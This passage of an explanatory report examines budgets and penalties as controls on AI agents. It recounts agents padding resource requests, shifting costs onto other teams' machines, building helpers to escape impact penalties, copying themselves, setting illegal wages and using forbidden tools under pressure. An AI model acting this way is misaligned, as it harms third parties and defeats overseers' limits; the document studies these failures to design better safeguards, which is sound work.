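The commenter who proposed the fixed penalty also disagreed with TurnTrout about what would count as success, complaining that TurnTrout tended to answer doubts by saying that nobody had found a case where anything bad happened. In the commenter's view, a measure that hasn't captured the underlying idea of impact may still fail in a case nobody has thought of. The history of baselines supports this caution. The starting state and the never-acted baseline both seem reasonable at first, but they fail in the sushi and vase examples.

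Even a reliable measure of side effects helps only if the principal is willing to use it. Turner and colleagues warn that if the penalty lowers an agent's performance, its developers may be tempted to cut corners on safety to gain a competitive advantage. In the database example, a penalty above 1.5 points per lost hour spares the other teams 2 hours of work, but the principal loses 3 points.

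## What the principal and the agent do not know

In the database example, a table listed the hours each plan would take and the work it would create for other teams. Real principals rarely have such a table. The agent may know better than its principal what a task needs, it may misjudge its own resource use, and perhaps neither knows whom a plan will harm.

### Padded requests

Suppose a principal gives its agent a series of jobs, half of which need 4 computing hours and half 10. The agent can tell them apart but the principal can't, so the principal asks how many hours the agent wants for each job. If spare hours are useful to the agent, perhaps because extra checking raises its score a little, it asks for 10 every time, and the principal learns nothing from the request. The principal can then either grant 10 hours every time, which is 3 more than necessary on average, or grant 4 and leave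 half the jobs unfinished.

Spare hours can also hurt other people. When log deletion is blocked, the database agent does the harmless night rebuild if it has 4 hours. If it has persuaded its principal to give it 10, it makes the full copy instead, and the other teams lose 2 hours of work.

Replacing the limit with a price doesn't make the agent more honest. Weitzman (1974), in *Prices vs. Quantities*, compared the two as ways for a planner to control a producer, such as a factory that pollutes. He points out that under either system the producer has a reason to distort what it tells the planner about its costs, but that it can't hide the facts once work begins if someone accurately monitors its output and spending. Monitoring helps less with an agent that tends to use its spare hours, because a record of 10 hours used doesn't show that the job needed them.

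A principal who notices the padding may decide to grant only what the agent used on the previous job. That teaches the agent to use its whole budget. If it finishes a short job in 4 hours, it gets 4 hours for the next job, which it will fail half the time. If finishing a job is worth 9 points, the agent loses 4.5 points on average by stopping early, and would lose none by spending another six hours on pointless checking. Government departments that rush to spend what is left at the end of the financial year are responding to the same incentive. An agent has this motive only if its score includes later jobs, but training that rewards it over a long series of jobs could create that motive.

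### What principal–agent theory offers

Economists have studied such problems for decades in principal–agent theory. One remedy is a menu of contracts, in which the principal lets the agent choose between 4 hours with a bonus and 10 hours without one, and gives the bonus only for finished jobs. If each spare hour is worth 1 point to the agent, it gains 6 points by taking 10 hours for a 4-hour job, so a bonus of slightly more than 6 makes the small budget the better choice. An agent with a long job still takes the 10 hours, because it couldn't finish in 4. The choice reveals which kind of job it is, but the principal gives up over 6 points to save 6 hours, which is worthwhile only if an hour is worth more to the principal than to the agent. Cutting the larger budget to 8 hours would reduce the necessary bonus to slightly more than 4 points, but the agent would then do the long jobs less well.

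The principal can also audit some jobs afterwards, working out how many hours the agent needed and penalising it for padding. If the principal audits one job in ten, the penalty must be at least 60 points to offset the 6 points gained by padding. If the agent can lose at most 15 points, the principal has to audit at least 40 per cent of jobs, and each audit takes an expert's time.

The principal can also reward accurate forecasts, for example by subtracting the square of the error from the agent's score. If an agent thinks a job is equally likely to take 4 or 10 hours, its best forecast is 7, which has an average penalty of 9, compared with 18 for a forecast of 10. This works well for things the forecaster can't influence, such as the weather. But an agent whose job takes 4 hours can forecast 10 and waste six hours to make the forecast exactly right. To stop this, the principal must also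 charge more than 1 point for each hour used, so it again faces the difficulty of choosing a price.

These schemes carry over to AI agents only in part. They depend on wages and fines, which for an AI agent would have to be points in the score it learns from. A company that rents a model from a developer usually can't change that score, and promising the agent points in its instructions may have no effect. The theory also usually assumes that the principal knows every action the agent could take, so it can help when an agent exaggerates its needs, but not when the agent finds a harmful shortcut that nobody has thought of.

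In other respects AI agents are easier to deal with than people. A principal can copy an agent and rerun the same job with a smaller budget, which makes audits easier. It can also ask several agents for estimates and accept the lowest, although copies of one model may all pad their estimates in the same way. Designers may be able to remove the motive to pad, since an agent with the kind of limited task Arbital describes has no use for spare hours.

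### Whether agents can forecast their own spending

An honest agent can still give a wrong estimate. BAGEN (Lin et al., June 2026) tests how well language-model agents predict their own resource use. Lin and colleagues first recorded each agent doing a task, without telling it to economise, then replayed the recording to the same model one turn at a time and asked how much more it would need to finish. The model could answer with a range or declare the task impossible within the budget. They kept the forecasts separate from the work because forecasting also uses tokens.

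A forecast range scored points only if it contained the number of tokens the agent went on to use, and narrower ranges scored higher. If the agent used 1,000 tokens, a forecast of 800 to 1,200 scored 0.6, which is 1 minus the range's width as a fraction of the true figure (400/1,000). A forecast of 900 to 950 scored zero because it did not include 1,000.

Five models each attempted box-pushing puzzles, questions that required searching for information, repairs to real software, and the management of a simulated business with limits on money, time and warehouse space. On the software repairs, the results were:

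| Model | Repairs completed | Forecast ranges that contained the true figure |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.9% | 30.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68.8% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.8% | 23.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 57.8% | 44.3% |
| Qwen3 235B | 33.3% | 6.5% |

The last column covers only successful runs. GPT-5.2 Instant came fourth at repairing software but gave the best ranges, so a principal can't assume that the most capable agent is also the best judge of its costs. The highest figure across all models and all four kinds of task was 50.2 per cent, for Gemini in the simulated business.

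The models were also slow to detect failure. In runs that eventually failed, they still rated the task feasible more than 70 per cent of the time after using 60 per cent of the budget. Their confidence dropped sharply only in the last fifth of the run. Stopping each run the first time the model rated the task impossible would still have saved between 28 and 64 per cent of the tokens in failed runs, depending on the model, and lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

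Training improved models' judgements of whether a task was feasible more than their estimates of its cost. On the box-pushing puzzles, a small model's accuracy in judging feasibility rose from 25.5 to about 90 per cent after it was trained on examples. With further training, the share of its estimated cost ranges that contained the true figure rose from 10.5 to 47 per cent. This share reached 78.5 per cent when the same model was trained on the simulated business, but two other small models trained on the puzzles never gave a range that contained the true figure. Models tested on a task they had not been trained on kept only 17 to 36 per cent of their reward.

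Agents tend to underestimate what a task needs, so a principal who grants exactly what an honest agent requests will often grant too little. Adding a margin to every request would correct for that but would also reward any agent that had already padded its own. Menus and payments for accuracy are also limited, because they can reveal only what the agent knows. An agent that mistakes a 10-hour job for a 4-hour one will choose the small budget and the bonus in good faith. It may then run out of hours halfway, perhaps after removing an index that other teams rely on.

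### Asking before acting

An agent that doesn't know whether a side effect matters can ask its user. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) describes a robot that has to cross an office to turn off a switch. The quickest route would dirty a carpet, and others would involve moving boxes or opening a door. The robot knows that it may change some things and must not change others. It treats everything it is unsure about as forbidden and finds the best plan under that assumption. It may then interrupt its user once to ask about a small number of items, in case the answer allows a better plan.

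To choose its question, the robot discards items that it would not want to change whatever the answer. It finds the rest by planning repeatedly. If nothing were forbidden, it would cross the carpet, so the carpet is relevant to the question. If the carpet were forbidden, it would move a box and open a door, so these are relevant too. It continues until it finds no new items.

The agent then compares the possible questions by their *regret*, which is how much better it could have done by asking a different question. It works out the largest regret each question could have under any combination of answers, and asks the question for which this maximum is smallest.

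The database agent could use the same method. The night rebuild is its safe plan, worth 6 points, and suppose it may ask about one other plan:

| Question | Worst case | Regret (points) |
|---|---|---|
| May I fill the shared machines? | No, but the principal would have allowed the full copy | 9 − 6 = 3 |
| May I interrupt everyone to swap in a copy? | No, but the principal would have allowed the 500 jobs | 10 − 6 = 4 |
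| May I delete the old logs? | No, but the principal would have allowed the 500 jobs | 10 − 6 = 4 |

The agent therefore asks whether it may fill the shared machines.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method in 1,500 simulated rooms, each a six-by-six grid with ten carpets that the robot's user might or might not want kept clean. The method always found a question as good as the best one found by exhaustive search, and did so faster. A simpler rule that added items greedily did almost as well when the robot could ask about only one or two carpets, but fell behind as that number grew. When few carpets mattered, or the robot could ask about nearly all of them, even random questions worked well. The experiment measured the quality of the questions and assumed the user's answers were right.

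Sometimes every plan changes something the agent isn't sure it may change, so it has no plan that it knows is safe. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, a follow-up by the same group, deals with this case. The agent tries to ask as few questions as possible, on average, before it either finds a safe plan or proves that none exists.

### Learning from feedback

An agent can't ask about an effect it has never considered. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) describes an agent that starts with no knowledge of its side effects and learns a penalty for them from people's reactions. It then looks for the plan with the lowest penalty among those that do its task nearly as well as possible. The *slack* is the permitted loss in performance. The agent can avoid all harm only if the slack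 is at least the difference in performance between the best plan and the best harmless plan. For the database agent, this is 10 − 6, or 4 points.

They tested several kinds of feedback on two simulated tasks. In one, a robot pushed a box across a floor and could dirty a rug. In the other, a car could splash pedestrians by driving through puddles too fast. An "oracle" with full knowledge of the side effects stood in for the human overseer:

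- When the oracle gave the exact penalty for randomly chosen actions, or disapproved every harmful one, about 500 answers were enough to reduce the harm significantly.
- When it disapproved only severe harms, the agent didn't learn to avoid mild ones.
- When it stopped the agent and corrected it during the task, the agent needed fewer examples, but somebody would have to watch it the whole time.
- When it demonstrated the task, the agent learned nothing about situations outside the demonstrations, and more demonstrations didn't always reduce the harm.

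The experiments used up to 7,000 answers to teach a robot about rugs on a grid of 225 squares. At ten seconds each, 500 answers would take a person almost an hour and a half, and 7,000 would take more than 19 hours, which is a lot of work for such a small task. The method also applies only to harms that appear immediately, follow reliably from the action and are not critical to safety, so it would not suit an agent like the one that deleted PocketOS's database.

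The agent must also be able to perceive what it is harming. When Saisubramanian and colleagues removed puddles and pedestrians from the information available to the car, it had trouble learning when to slow down, because the same speed could be harmless or harmful depending on the place. A database agent with no record of who uses a set of logs would have the same trouble, even if people corrected it repeatedly.

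They also propose changing the agent's surroundings, for instance by removing the rug. This doesn't require the agent to learn anything, and it works even if every route crosses the rug. Railway did something similar when it stopped deletions from taking effect immediately.

### People who are never asked

Both methods rely on the agent's user or overseer. The office robot asks its user about carpets and boxes that presumably belong to that user or an employer. The car splashes pedestrians, but the overseer decides how much that matters. Saisubramanian and colleagues let the penalty depend on the user's tolerance, so the car will learn to splash pedestrians if its driver doesn't mind.

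The database agent asks its principal whether it may fill the shared machines. Saying yes gains the principal 4 points but makes the other teams lose 60 hours of work. If the agent could not have asked anyone, it would have treated the machines as off limits and done the harmless night rebuild. Asking protects others only if the agent asks them or the principal takes their losses seriously.

Asking the other teams directly would be feasible within one company. It is harder when the people affected are a customer's customers, like the drivers who had booked PocketOS rental cars. An agent may not know that they exist, and even if it did, asking a thousand people a one-minute question would take more than sixteen hours of their time in total.

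### Whether a limit or a price copes better with uncertainty

At some point the principal has to stop asking and set a budget. If it knew all the costs and benefits, a suitable limit or price would usually lead to the same result. Weitzman worked out whether a limit or a price works better when the planner is unsure about the producer's costs.

Suppose a company wants an agent to leave some shared machines free for other teams for part of each week. Each extra free hour costs the agent's own work something, its *marginal cost*, and is worth something to the other teams, its *marginal benefit*. The company can require a fixed number of free hours, which amounts to a limit on use. Or it can pay the agent a fixed number of points for each free hour, which has the same effect as charging for each hour of use. Weitzman's formula, for small uncertainties, is

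advantage of price = σ²(B″ + C″) / (2C″²)

The advantage is the average gain from using the best price instead of the best limit, and a negative number means that the limit is better. The symbols are:

- σ² is the variance of marginal cost, the average squared error in the company's estimate of it.
- C″ is how much the marginal cost rises with each extra free hour. It is positive, because the agent gives up its least useful hours first.
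- B″ is how much the marginal benefit changes with each extra free hour. It is negative, because the first free hours help the other teams most.

Suppose the company expects the tenth free hour to cost the agent 20 points and to be worth 20 points to the others. It can set a limit that requires 10 free hours, or it can pay the agent a price of 20 points for each free hour. The company's estimate of the marginal cost is equally likely to be 4 points too high or 4 points too low, so the variance σ² is 16. The marginal cost rises by 2 points with each additional free hour, so C″ is 2. The agent always leaves 10 hours free under the limit, but under the price it leaves 8 if its costs are higher than expected and 12 if they are lower.

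If the benefit of each extra hour falls slowly, with B″ at −1, the formula gives 16 × (−1 + 2) / 8 = 2, so the price is better by 2 points on average. The ideal number of free hours would be about 8.7 when costs are high and 11.3 when they are low, and the price comes closer to both than the limit does. If the benefit falls quickly, with B″ at −5, the formula gives 16 × (−5 + 2) / 8 = −6, so the limit is better by 6 points on average. The ideal is then about 9.4 or 10.6 hours, and the agent responds too strongly to the price.

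A threshold is an extreme case of a steep curve. Weitzman's example is the amount of pollution that makes a river just unfit for swimming. A website might cope with 1,000 requests a minute and crash at slightly more. If the principal sets a price per request, the agent decides how many to make, and the principal can't predict that number without knowing the agent's costs, so it may exceed the threshold. A limit set below the threshold prevents that, if the principal knows roughly where the threshold is and no one else is adding requests.

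Limits are also safer when the agent's marginal cost hardly changes, because a small error in the price then changes its behaviour a lot. If B″ is −1 and C″ falls from 2 to 0.5, the agent leaves either 2 or 18 hours free, and the price goes from 2 points better than the limit to 16 points worse. Weitzman concluded that prices can go disastrously wrong in more circumstances than limits can, and that cautious planners will therefore often prefer limits.

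The harm from carbon dioxide, by contrast, favours a price. Weitzman (2018) explains in *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing* that the damage comes from the total amount in the atmosphere, to which five or ten years of emissions add only a small fraction. Each tonne emitted in that period therefore does about as much harm as the next. He also notes that a price combined with upper and lower limits does better than either alone. In the example with B″ at −5, the company could require at least 9 free hours and pay 20 points for each free hour up to 11. The agent would then leave either 9 or 11 hours free, which is half a point better on average than a fixed 10.

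#### Assumptions that an AI agent may break

In Weitzman's model, the producer learns its own costs by trial and error and then responds exactly to the price. Agents that misjudge their spending as badly as those in BAGEN may not respond so exactly. The model also assumes smooth cost and benefit curves, but an agent may have only a few very different plans to choose from, including some that it would not choose at any price.

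The formula assumes that errors about costs are unrelated to errors about benefits. But at the end of a financial quarter, say, the agent and the other teams may all need the machines more than usual. A price then leads the agent to leave fewer hours free when the others need them more. If the benefit of a free hour is 3 points higher than expected whenever its cost is 4 points higher, and 3 lower whenever its cost is 4 lower, the price in the first example does 4 points worse than the limit instead of 2 points better.

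Prices do better when there are many independent producers, partly because those with low costs produce more. This advantage disappears if all their costs rise and fall together. A thousand copies of one model doing similar jobs may therefore behave more like a single producer than like many independent ones.

Weitzman also assumes that the planner can't revise its instructions immediately. Software can adjust an agent's price after every step, so the initial choice matters less for harms that build up slowly, but these adjustments don't help with a deletion that finishes in nine seconds.

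Finally, somebody has to be able to measure the quantity being controlled. Weitzman gives the example of an open-pit mine whose pollution seeps into the ground. Nobody can measure how much escapes, but an inspector can easily check whether the mine has installed the required equipment. Similarly, a principal who can't measure the harm its agent does to other people can still check which tools the agent can use.

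## How a budget can encourage harm: shifted costs and risk-taking

A badly set budget can fail to prevent harm and can even give the agent a new reason to cause it. If the hours charged to the agent are scarce or heavily penalized, it gains by doing its work with hours that nobody counts. If its budget is nearly gone, it has little left to lose, and a risky plan may score better than a careful one. The argument that limited resources limit harm depends on neither of these happening.

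### Saving on the account at other people's expense

Suppose the company has blocked the deletion of logs and deducts 1 point from the database agent's score for each computing hour on its account. The agent chooses the night rebuild, which takes 4 hours and scores 6 − 4 = 2. Then it finds that it can run most of the rebuild on another team's old, slow machine. This uses only 1 hour on the agent's account, a saving of 3 hours, but takes up 12 hours of the other team's machine time. The database ends up just as fast, so this plan scores 6 − 1 = 5, and the agent chooses it.

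Without a penalty per hour, the agent would gain nothing by moving the rebuild, and the higher the penalty, the more it gains. A limit on hours can also encourage the agent to move the rebuild. With a limit of 3 hours, the agent can't do the rebuild on its own machine but can still do it on the other team's.

If the account also charged 1 point for each of the other team's hours, the plan would score 6 − 13 = −7, and the agent would go back to using its own machine. Any charge above a quarter of a point per borrowed hour would be enough, because the 12 hours would then cost the agent more than the 3 points it saves. The principal therefore needs to know that the agent is using other people's hours, but doesn't need an exact price for them.

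Besides borrowing a machine, an agent could pass work to a helper whose use nobody records, or acquire new resources of its own. The conservation rule covers helpers only if the monitoring software has a record of them. AI agents have already used computers that nobody had approved for them. In the most prominent case, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents got into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face, as Pearson recounts in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*.

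Forbidding an agent to acquire resources helps but is not always enough. In one test in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), one agent's rate of copying itself fell sharply, to 20 per cent, when the instructions forbade any expansion of resources. The rate rose to 30 per cent when the instructions also threatened shutdown if the agent failed its task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet never copied itself under either set of instructions.

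An agent can also save its principal money by underpaying workers. In *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm*, Ling, Han and Wang (2026) had eight language models set wages over 30 simulated periods, with a target for labour costs that tightened every ten periods. In the last ten, the target was 2,200 yuan, below the legal minimum wage of 2,320. Five of the models then set illegal wages in between 47 and 100 per cent of their decisions, while the other three never did.

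Each model also went through the 30 periods with the target fixed at its starting level, and none paid less than the minimum. Since only the target differed, this is good evidence that the tighter target caused the violations. The target was a goal, not an enforced limit, but it rewarded the same kind of saving. The employer's costs fell because the workers received less than the law required.

### Helpers that a side-effect measure misses

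An agent may also be able to shift its effects to where an impact measure doesn't count them. Attainable utility preservation, for example, penalizes only changes in how well the agent itself could achieve its extra goals. In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, Armstrong argues that the agent can therefore avoid the penalty by building a helper.

In his example, a robot in a small grid world earns a reward when any robot reaches a blue button. The only extra goal is to press a red button, eight steps from where the robot starts. In one version, the robot is penalised whenever it is better able to press the red button than it was at the start. The short corridor to the blue button runs past the red one, so a heavily penalised robot takes a long detour.

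Suppose, for illustration, that the value of pressing the red button shrinks by 10 per cent for each step the robot is away from it. The value is about 0.43 at the start, eight steps away (0.9⁸), and 0.9 from one step away. Walking past the button therefore adds about 0.47 to the penalty.

Instead, the robot can assemble a second robot from nearby parts and send it down the short corridor. The builder stays eight steps from the red button, so its own value remains 0.43 and it incurs no penalty. It also collects its reward sooner than if it had taken the detour.

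This works only if the builder gives up some control over the helper. If the helper would press the red button on command, the builder could get the button pressed in one step, and the measure would count that as a gain in the builder's power. The penalty therefore gives the builder a reason to release a helper it can't redirect. With the stepwise inaction baseline, the builder can also avoid any later penalty by doing nothing once the helper is running. Its action then always matches the baseline, so the penalty stays at zero whatever the helper does.

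One reply is that the measure should count the helper's abilities too, but Armstrong argues that a helper is hard to define. The builder could get the same result by rolling a boulder down the corridor, and it makes no sense to ask how quickly the boulder could reach the red button if it tried. A robot that can only walk straight ahead is not very different from the boulder.

Penalising losses of power works better than penalising gains, which the penalty in this example already does without solving the problem. If there is only one set of legs and the builder gives them to an independent helper, the builder can no longer reach the red button and incurs a penalty for that loss. The builder can still use an obedient helper without penalty, because it keeps its power through the helper.

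A penalty on both gains and losses is harder to avoid, though Armstrong thinks an agent could manage it. He compares this to carrying very little cash while always being able to get more, which anyone with a bank card can do. The agent may not need a helper. For example, if it makes itself unable to turn while walking, it can walk straight past the red button without ever being able to press it. The measure depends on what the agent could do later, so the agent can lower its penalty by closing off some of its own options.

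These examples are small and have only one extra goal. With many goals, a helper would have to keep the builder's ability to achieve each one almost unchanged. Armstrong expects that an intelligent agent with many possible actions could still do this, but he has demonstrated it only in simple cases.

Helpers are easier to include in an account of computing time, because a company that rents out machines can meter every program that runs on them without deciding which ones are helpers. But its meter doesn't cover anyone else's machines, so the account would still leave out a helper running elsewhere.

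### Gambling with the last of the budget

Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, study agents that must stop when their budget runs out. In their model, good outcomes add to the budget and bad ones reduce it, but it can't fall below zero. The agent therefore has *limited liability*, meaning it can't lose more than its remaining budget, however large the loss it causes.

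Their example is an AI assistant whose budget is its user's patience. A very dissatisfied user scores −100, a dissatisfied one −20, a neutral one 1 and a satisfied one 10. The assistant can ask for more detail, give a moderate answer, or give an extreme, deeply detailed answer. Asking for more detail always leaves the user neutral. The moderate answer satisfies the user 90 per cent of the time and otherwise leaves them dissatisfied. The extreme answer satisfies the user 95 per cent of the time and otherwise leaves them very dissatisfied.

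Suppose there is one round left and the assistant has a budget of 10. A loss of 20 or 100 then costs it only 10:

| Action | Average score with full losses | Average score with losses cut off at 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 7 | 8 |
| Extreme answer | 4.5 | 9 |

The moderate answer is best when losses count in full. If the assistant's losses are capped at 10, it chooses the extreme answer, because it loses no more from a disaster than from an ordinary failure, and a disaster is half as likely. The user still loses the full 100 in a disaster.

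With a budget above 50, the assistant prefers the moderate answer, which is the better choice. At exactly 50, the extreme answer is worth 9.5 − 2.5 = 7, the same as the moderate one. The budget has to be large enough for the worst loss to outweigh the extreme answer's higher chance of success, but it doesn't have to cover that loss of 100 in full.

#### When a low budget makes an agent cautious

A low budget doesn't always make an agent reckless. With many rounds left, an agent that runs out loses everything it could have earned later, so it may become more cautious than its principal would like. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove three results:

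- With a large enough budget, the agent chooses the action with the best average score, as if it had no budget. The amount it needs falls as the end approaches.
- With a low budget and a long time to go, the agent tends to choose whatever is most likely to keep it going, even if it scores less.
- With a low budget and little time left, the agent chooses the action with the most to gain and ignores how bad the losses could be.

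The assistant's best choice depends on how many rounds remain. If it starts with a budget of 10 and asks for more detail 11 times, it reaches 21, which is enough to survive a dissatisfied user. It can then give moderate answers worth 7 points each. A successful extreme answer followed by one question also brings the budget to 21, but nine rounds sooner, which is worth about 63 points. However, the extreme answer has a 5 per cent chance of ending the conversation. Ignoring later bad luck, the expected loss from that risk exceeds 63 points when more than about 180 rounds remain. This fits the exact solution by Jarne Ornia and colleagues, in which the assistant gives up the risky answer somewhere between 100 and 200 rounds.

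An agent that counts its side effects could have the same reason to gamble. Suppose the database agent may cause other teams at most 2 hours of work, and the company stops it if it exceeds that. If the agent knows that the worst consequence is being stopped, a plan that might cause them 60 hours of work is no worse for it than one that might cause 3.

#### Why a bigger penalty may not help

Increasing a penalty that already exceeds the agent's budget does not change its choice, because the agent can lose no more than its budget. If a very dissatisfied user scored −1,000 instead of −100, the extreme answer would be worth −40.5 to an assistant that bore the full loss. But an assistant with a budget of 10 still loses only 10, so the extreme answer is still worth 9 to it.

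Jarne Ornia and colleagues suggest rewarding a safe alternative instead. In the example, the principal could raise the score for a neutral user from 1 to more than 9, so that asking for more detail beats the extreme answer. This prevents the disaster, but the assistant now asks a question when a moderate answer would have served the user better. The approach also requires an action that shares no possible outcomes with the dangerous one. Without such an action, they can't guarantee that changing the scores will prevent the disaster.

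They assume the principal can score outcomes but not the agent's actions. A principal who can recognise the extreme answer in advance can forbid it, as the company did with log deletion.

#### The judgment-proof problem

In 1986, the economist Steven Shavell described a similar weakness in the law, which he called the "judgment proof problem". As Pearson summarises it, the threat of damages deters people only up to the value of what a court can take from them. For example, telling a ten-year-old that a mistake would cost $10 million may have no more effect than telling them it would cost $10,000.

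A hypothetical firm with $10,000 could spend $2,000 to prevent a 10 per cent chance of doing $100,000 of damage. The precaution would save others $10,000 on average. But the firm can't lose more than it has, so skipping the precaution would cost it only $1,000 on average, even if the fine were larger. The firm therefore does better by taking the risk.

The assistant with a budget of 10 is in much the same position, but its willingness to take risks also depends on how much time it has left. It may be too careful at the start of a long job and reckless at the end, so a principal who tests it only at the start could miss the danger.

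### Evidence from language models

Jarne Ornia and colleagues offered five language models a gamble. Each started with $1 and could choose a silver coin, which always paid $1, or a gold coin, which won or lost $10 with equal probability. A player who ran out of money had to stop. In a three-round game, a player who chooses gold first finishes with about $6.88 on average, compared with $6.50 for silver, because a player with $1 can't lose the full $10.

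With three rounds to play and no limit on thinking time, the three reasoning models (o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose gold, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash chose silver. When told to answer quickly, the reasoning models also chose silver. With ten rounds, all five models chose silver.

This fits the theory, but it is weak evidence about how agents behave at work. Jarne Ornia and colleagues present it as a qualitative check without statistical weight. The models had instructions to maximise their returns, and no one else stood to lose anything. Gemini 2.5 Pro also reached the predicted answer in the ten-round game through a faulty calculation that counted the full $10 loss against it. The test shows that some models can work out when limited liability benefits them, but not that they would exploit it at someone else's expense.

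#### PropensityBench

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025), a much larger test, put twelve models under pressure to break a safety rule. Its simulated jobs covered cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, and agents that copy themselves or gather resources. Each job offered a safe tool and a forbidden, harmful one for the same task, and the instructions described the harm. The safe tool always returned an error, so an agent could finish only by using the forbidden one.

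If an agent held out, it received up to twelve increasingly urgent messages. These applied one of six kinds of pressure, including deadlines, financial losses and dwindling resources such as processing power. The other three kinds concerned the agent's own survival, its influence and whether anyone was watching. The percentages below are the share of jobs in which the model used the forbidden tool:

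| Model | No pressure | With pressure messages |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% |
| Average of all twelve | 18.6% | 46.9% |

When asked, the models identified the tool as forbidden in more than 99 per cent of cases, so ignorance of the rule doesn't explain these results. All six kinds of pressure raised the rate.

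However, the comparison probably overstates the effect of pressure. An agent failed if it used the forbidden tool even once, and it had up to 156 turns with pressure but only up to 12 without. Some of the increase may come from the extra chances to fail. A run of the same length with neutral messages would have separated the effect of pressure from the effect of more turns, much as the unrelated sentence served as a control in Nabi and colleagues' budget experiment. Many models used the forbidden tool immediately after a pressure message, which suggests that the messages mattered, but a neutral reminder to continue might also have had some effect.

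#### Rules that stand in the way of the goal

Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, gave agents tasks that conflicted with a rule. In one test, an agent had to get someone to Tokyo by nine in the morning without using air travel, but the fastest train would arrive five hours late. After checking the trains, the agent decided to book a flight as an exception. When the request was not worded urgently, the agent explained that no permitted route was available.

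Across all the tasks, GPT-4o satisfied 71.1 per cent of its constraints under low pressure and 54.5 per cent under high pressure, while its success rate rose from 60.9 to 69.0 per cent. Breaking the rules seems to have helped it complete tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro's compliance fell further, from 69.2 to 46.8 per cent, but its success rate also fell, from 66.3 to 58.5 per cent, so breaking rules under pressure doesn't always help.

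Ling and colleagues provide stronger evidence that rising targets cause violations, because they compared rising targets with fixed ones over the same number of periods. In a second simulation, the models managed investments with a cap on their holdings of a risky asset. All eight kept to the cap for the first ten periods. The return target then rose beyond what any permitted trade could achieve, and the average violation rate jumped to 87.5 per cent. With a fixed target, it stayed at zero.

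Seven of the eight models went from full compliance to breaking the cap in at least 90 per cent of decisions as soon as the target rose, so a principal watching for a gradual rise in violations would have had no warning. Asking the models directly to break the rule would not have revealed the danger either. In separate one-off tests, all eight refused such a request, but two broke the cap more than 90 per cent of the time when they were given a target to meet instead.

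These studies show that agents often break rules when they can't finish a task any other way, but the studies don't isolate the effect of a nearly empty budget. An experiment could do that by giving agents the same task, leaving a safe way to finish it, and varying only how much budget remained.

### Remedies

A larger budget in reserve gives the agent more to lose. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that a budget equal to the largest possible gain or loss times the number of rounds left is always enough to remove the distortion. For the assistant's last round that is 100, although anything above 50 is enough. The evidence is purely theoretical, and a reserve that the agent can spend could enable harm. Extra computing hours, for example, might let the database agent run the 500 parallel jobs.

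The company could instead reserve 4 hours that the agent may use only to restore the database index if a job goes wrong. This would leave fewer jobs half finished. But if the agent can't lose those hours by gambling, reserving them doesn't make gambling less attractive.

An agent that can't finish a task safely should be able to say so and stop without a penalty. But the assistant with a budget of 10 would still prefer the extreme answer to stopping, because the extreme answer is worth 9 and stopping scores 0. If the principal rewarded stopping with more than 9, the assistant would stop even when it could have given a useful moderate answer. The reward would have to depend on whether the task really was impossible, which somebody would need to check.

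The experiments provide little evidence of how well this works. In PropensityBench, agents could give up, but doing so triggered the next, more urgent message. GPT-4o gave up more often than any other model, at 52.1 per cent of the pressure levels, and still used the forbidden tool in 46.1 per cent of jobs. Jiang and Tang counted a well-explained refusal as a success when a task was impossible, but they used this only to score the results, not to reward the agents.

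The agent or its principal could put up a deposit and lose it if the agent does harm. If losing a point of deposit matters as much to the assistant as losing a point of budget, a deposit of more than 40 points on top of its budget of 10 would make it choose the moderate answer. Unlike a spendable reserve, a deposit doesn't let the agent do more.

Pearson considers requiring assets from agents that nobody can trace to a responsible person or company. For this to work, an agent would need a lasting identity, assets that a court could seize, and a reason to value money. Agents can't currently own anything legally. Pearson also warns that very high requirements could drive activity to places with weaker rules, and notes that banks that met their capital requirements before the 2008 financial crisis still had too little capital.

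If the agent has a known principal, it would be simpler to take the deposit from them. This doesn't depend on the agent caring about money, and it gives the principal a reason to set a safer budget. Support for deposits comes from economic reasoning and the experience of banks, not from tests with AI agents.

Since agents gamble most when little time remains, a principal could make an agent's later budgets depend on how it finishes the current job. In the model of Jarne Ornia and colleagues, a long enough horizon makes an agent with a low budget cautious. However, the assistant would need roughly 180 more rounds to become cautious, and it would spend many of them asking questions instead of answering.

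Jiang and Tang kept urgent messages and failing tools away from the part of the agent that makes decisions. This reduced the loss of compliance under pressure from 22.4 to 12.5 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only from 16.6 to 14.6 for GPT-4o. Repeating the safety rules or asking GPT-4o to review its own plans didn't reduce the loss.

In Ling and colleagues' two simulations, none of the eight models broke the wage law or the investment cap when the target was fixed. Violations appeared only after the target had moved beyond what any permitted action could achieve. A principal who knows roughly what is achievable can therefore avoid some of the danger by demanding only savings or returns that the agent can achieve within the rules.

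## How to divide a budget among several agents

A company that runs several agents has to set a budget for each, and giving one agent more hours leaves fewer for the others. The conservation rule stops the agents' budgets from adding up to more than the total, but it doesn't determine each agent's share. The best division depends on whether the company counts only what its agents produce or also the harm their work does to other people.

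Suppose two agents, X and Y, share ten computing hours. X's work is worth 10 points an hour for the first two hours and 1 point an hour after that. Y's work is worth 4 points an hour for up to eight hours, but each of those hours costs people outside the company 5 points. These invented figures give the following results:

| Rule | Hours for X | Hours for Y | Output (points) | Output minus harm (points) |
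|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 5 | 5 | 43 | 18 |
| Shares by estimated need | 2 | 8 | 52 | 12 |
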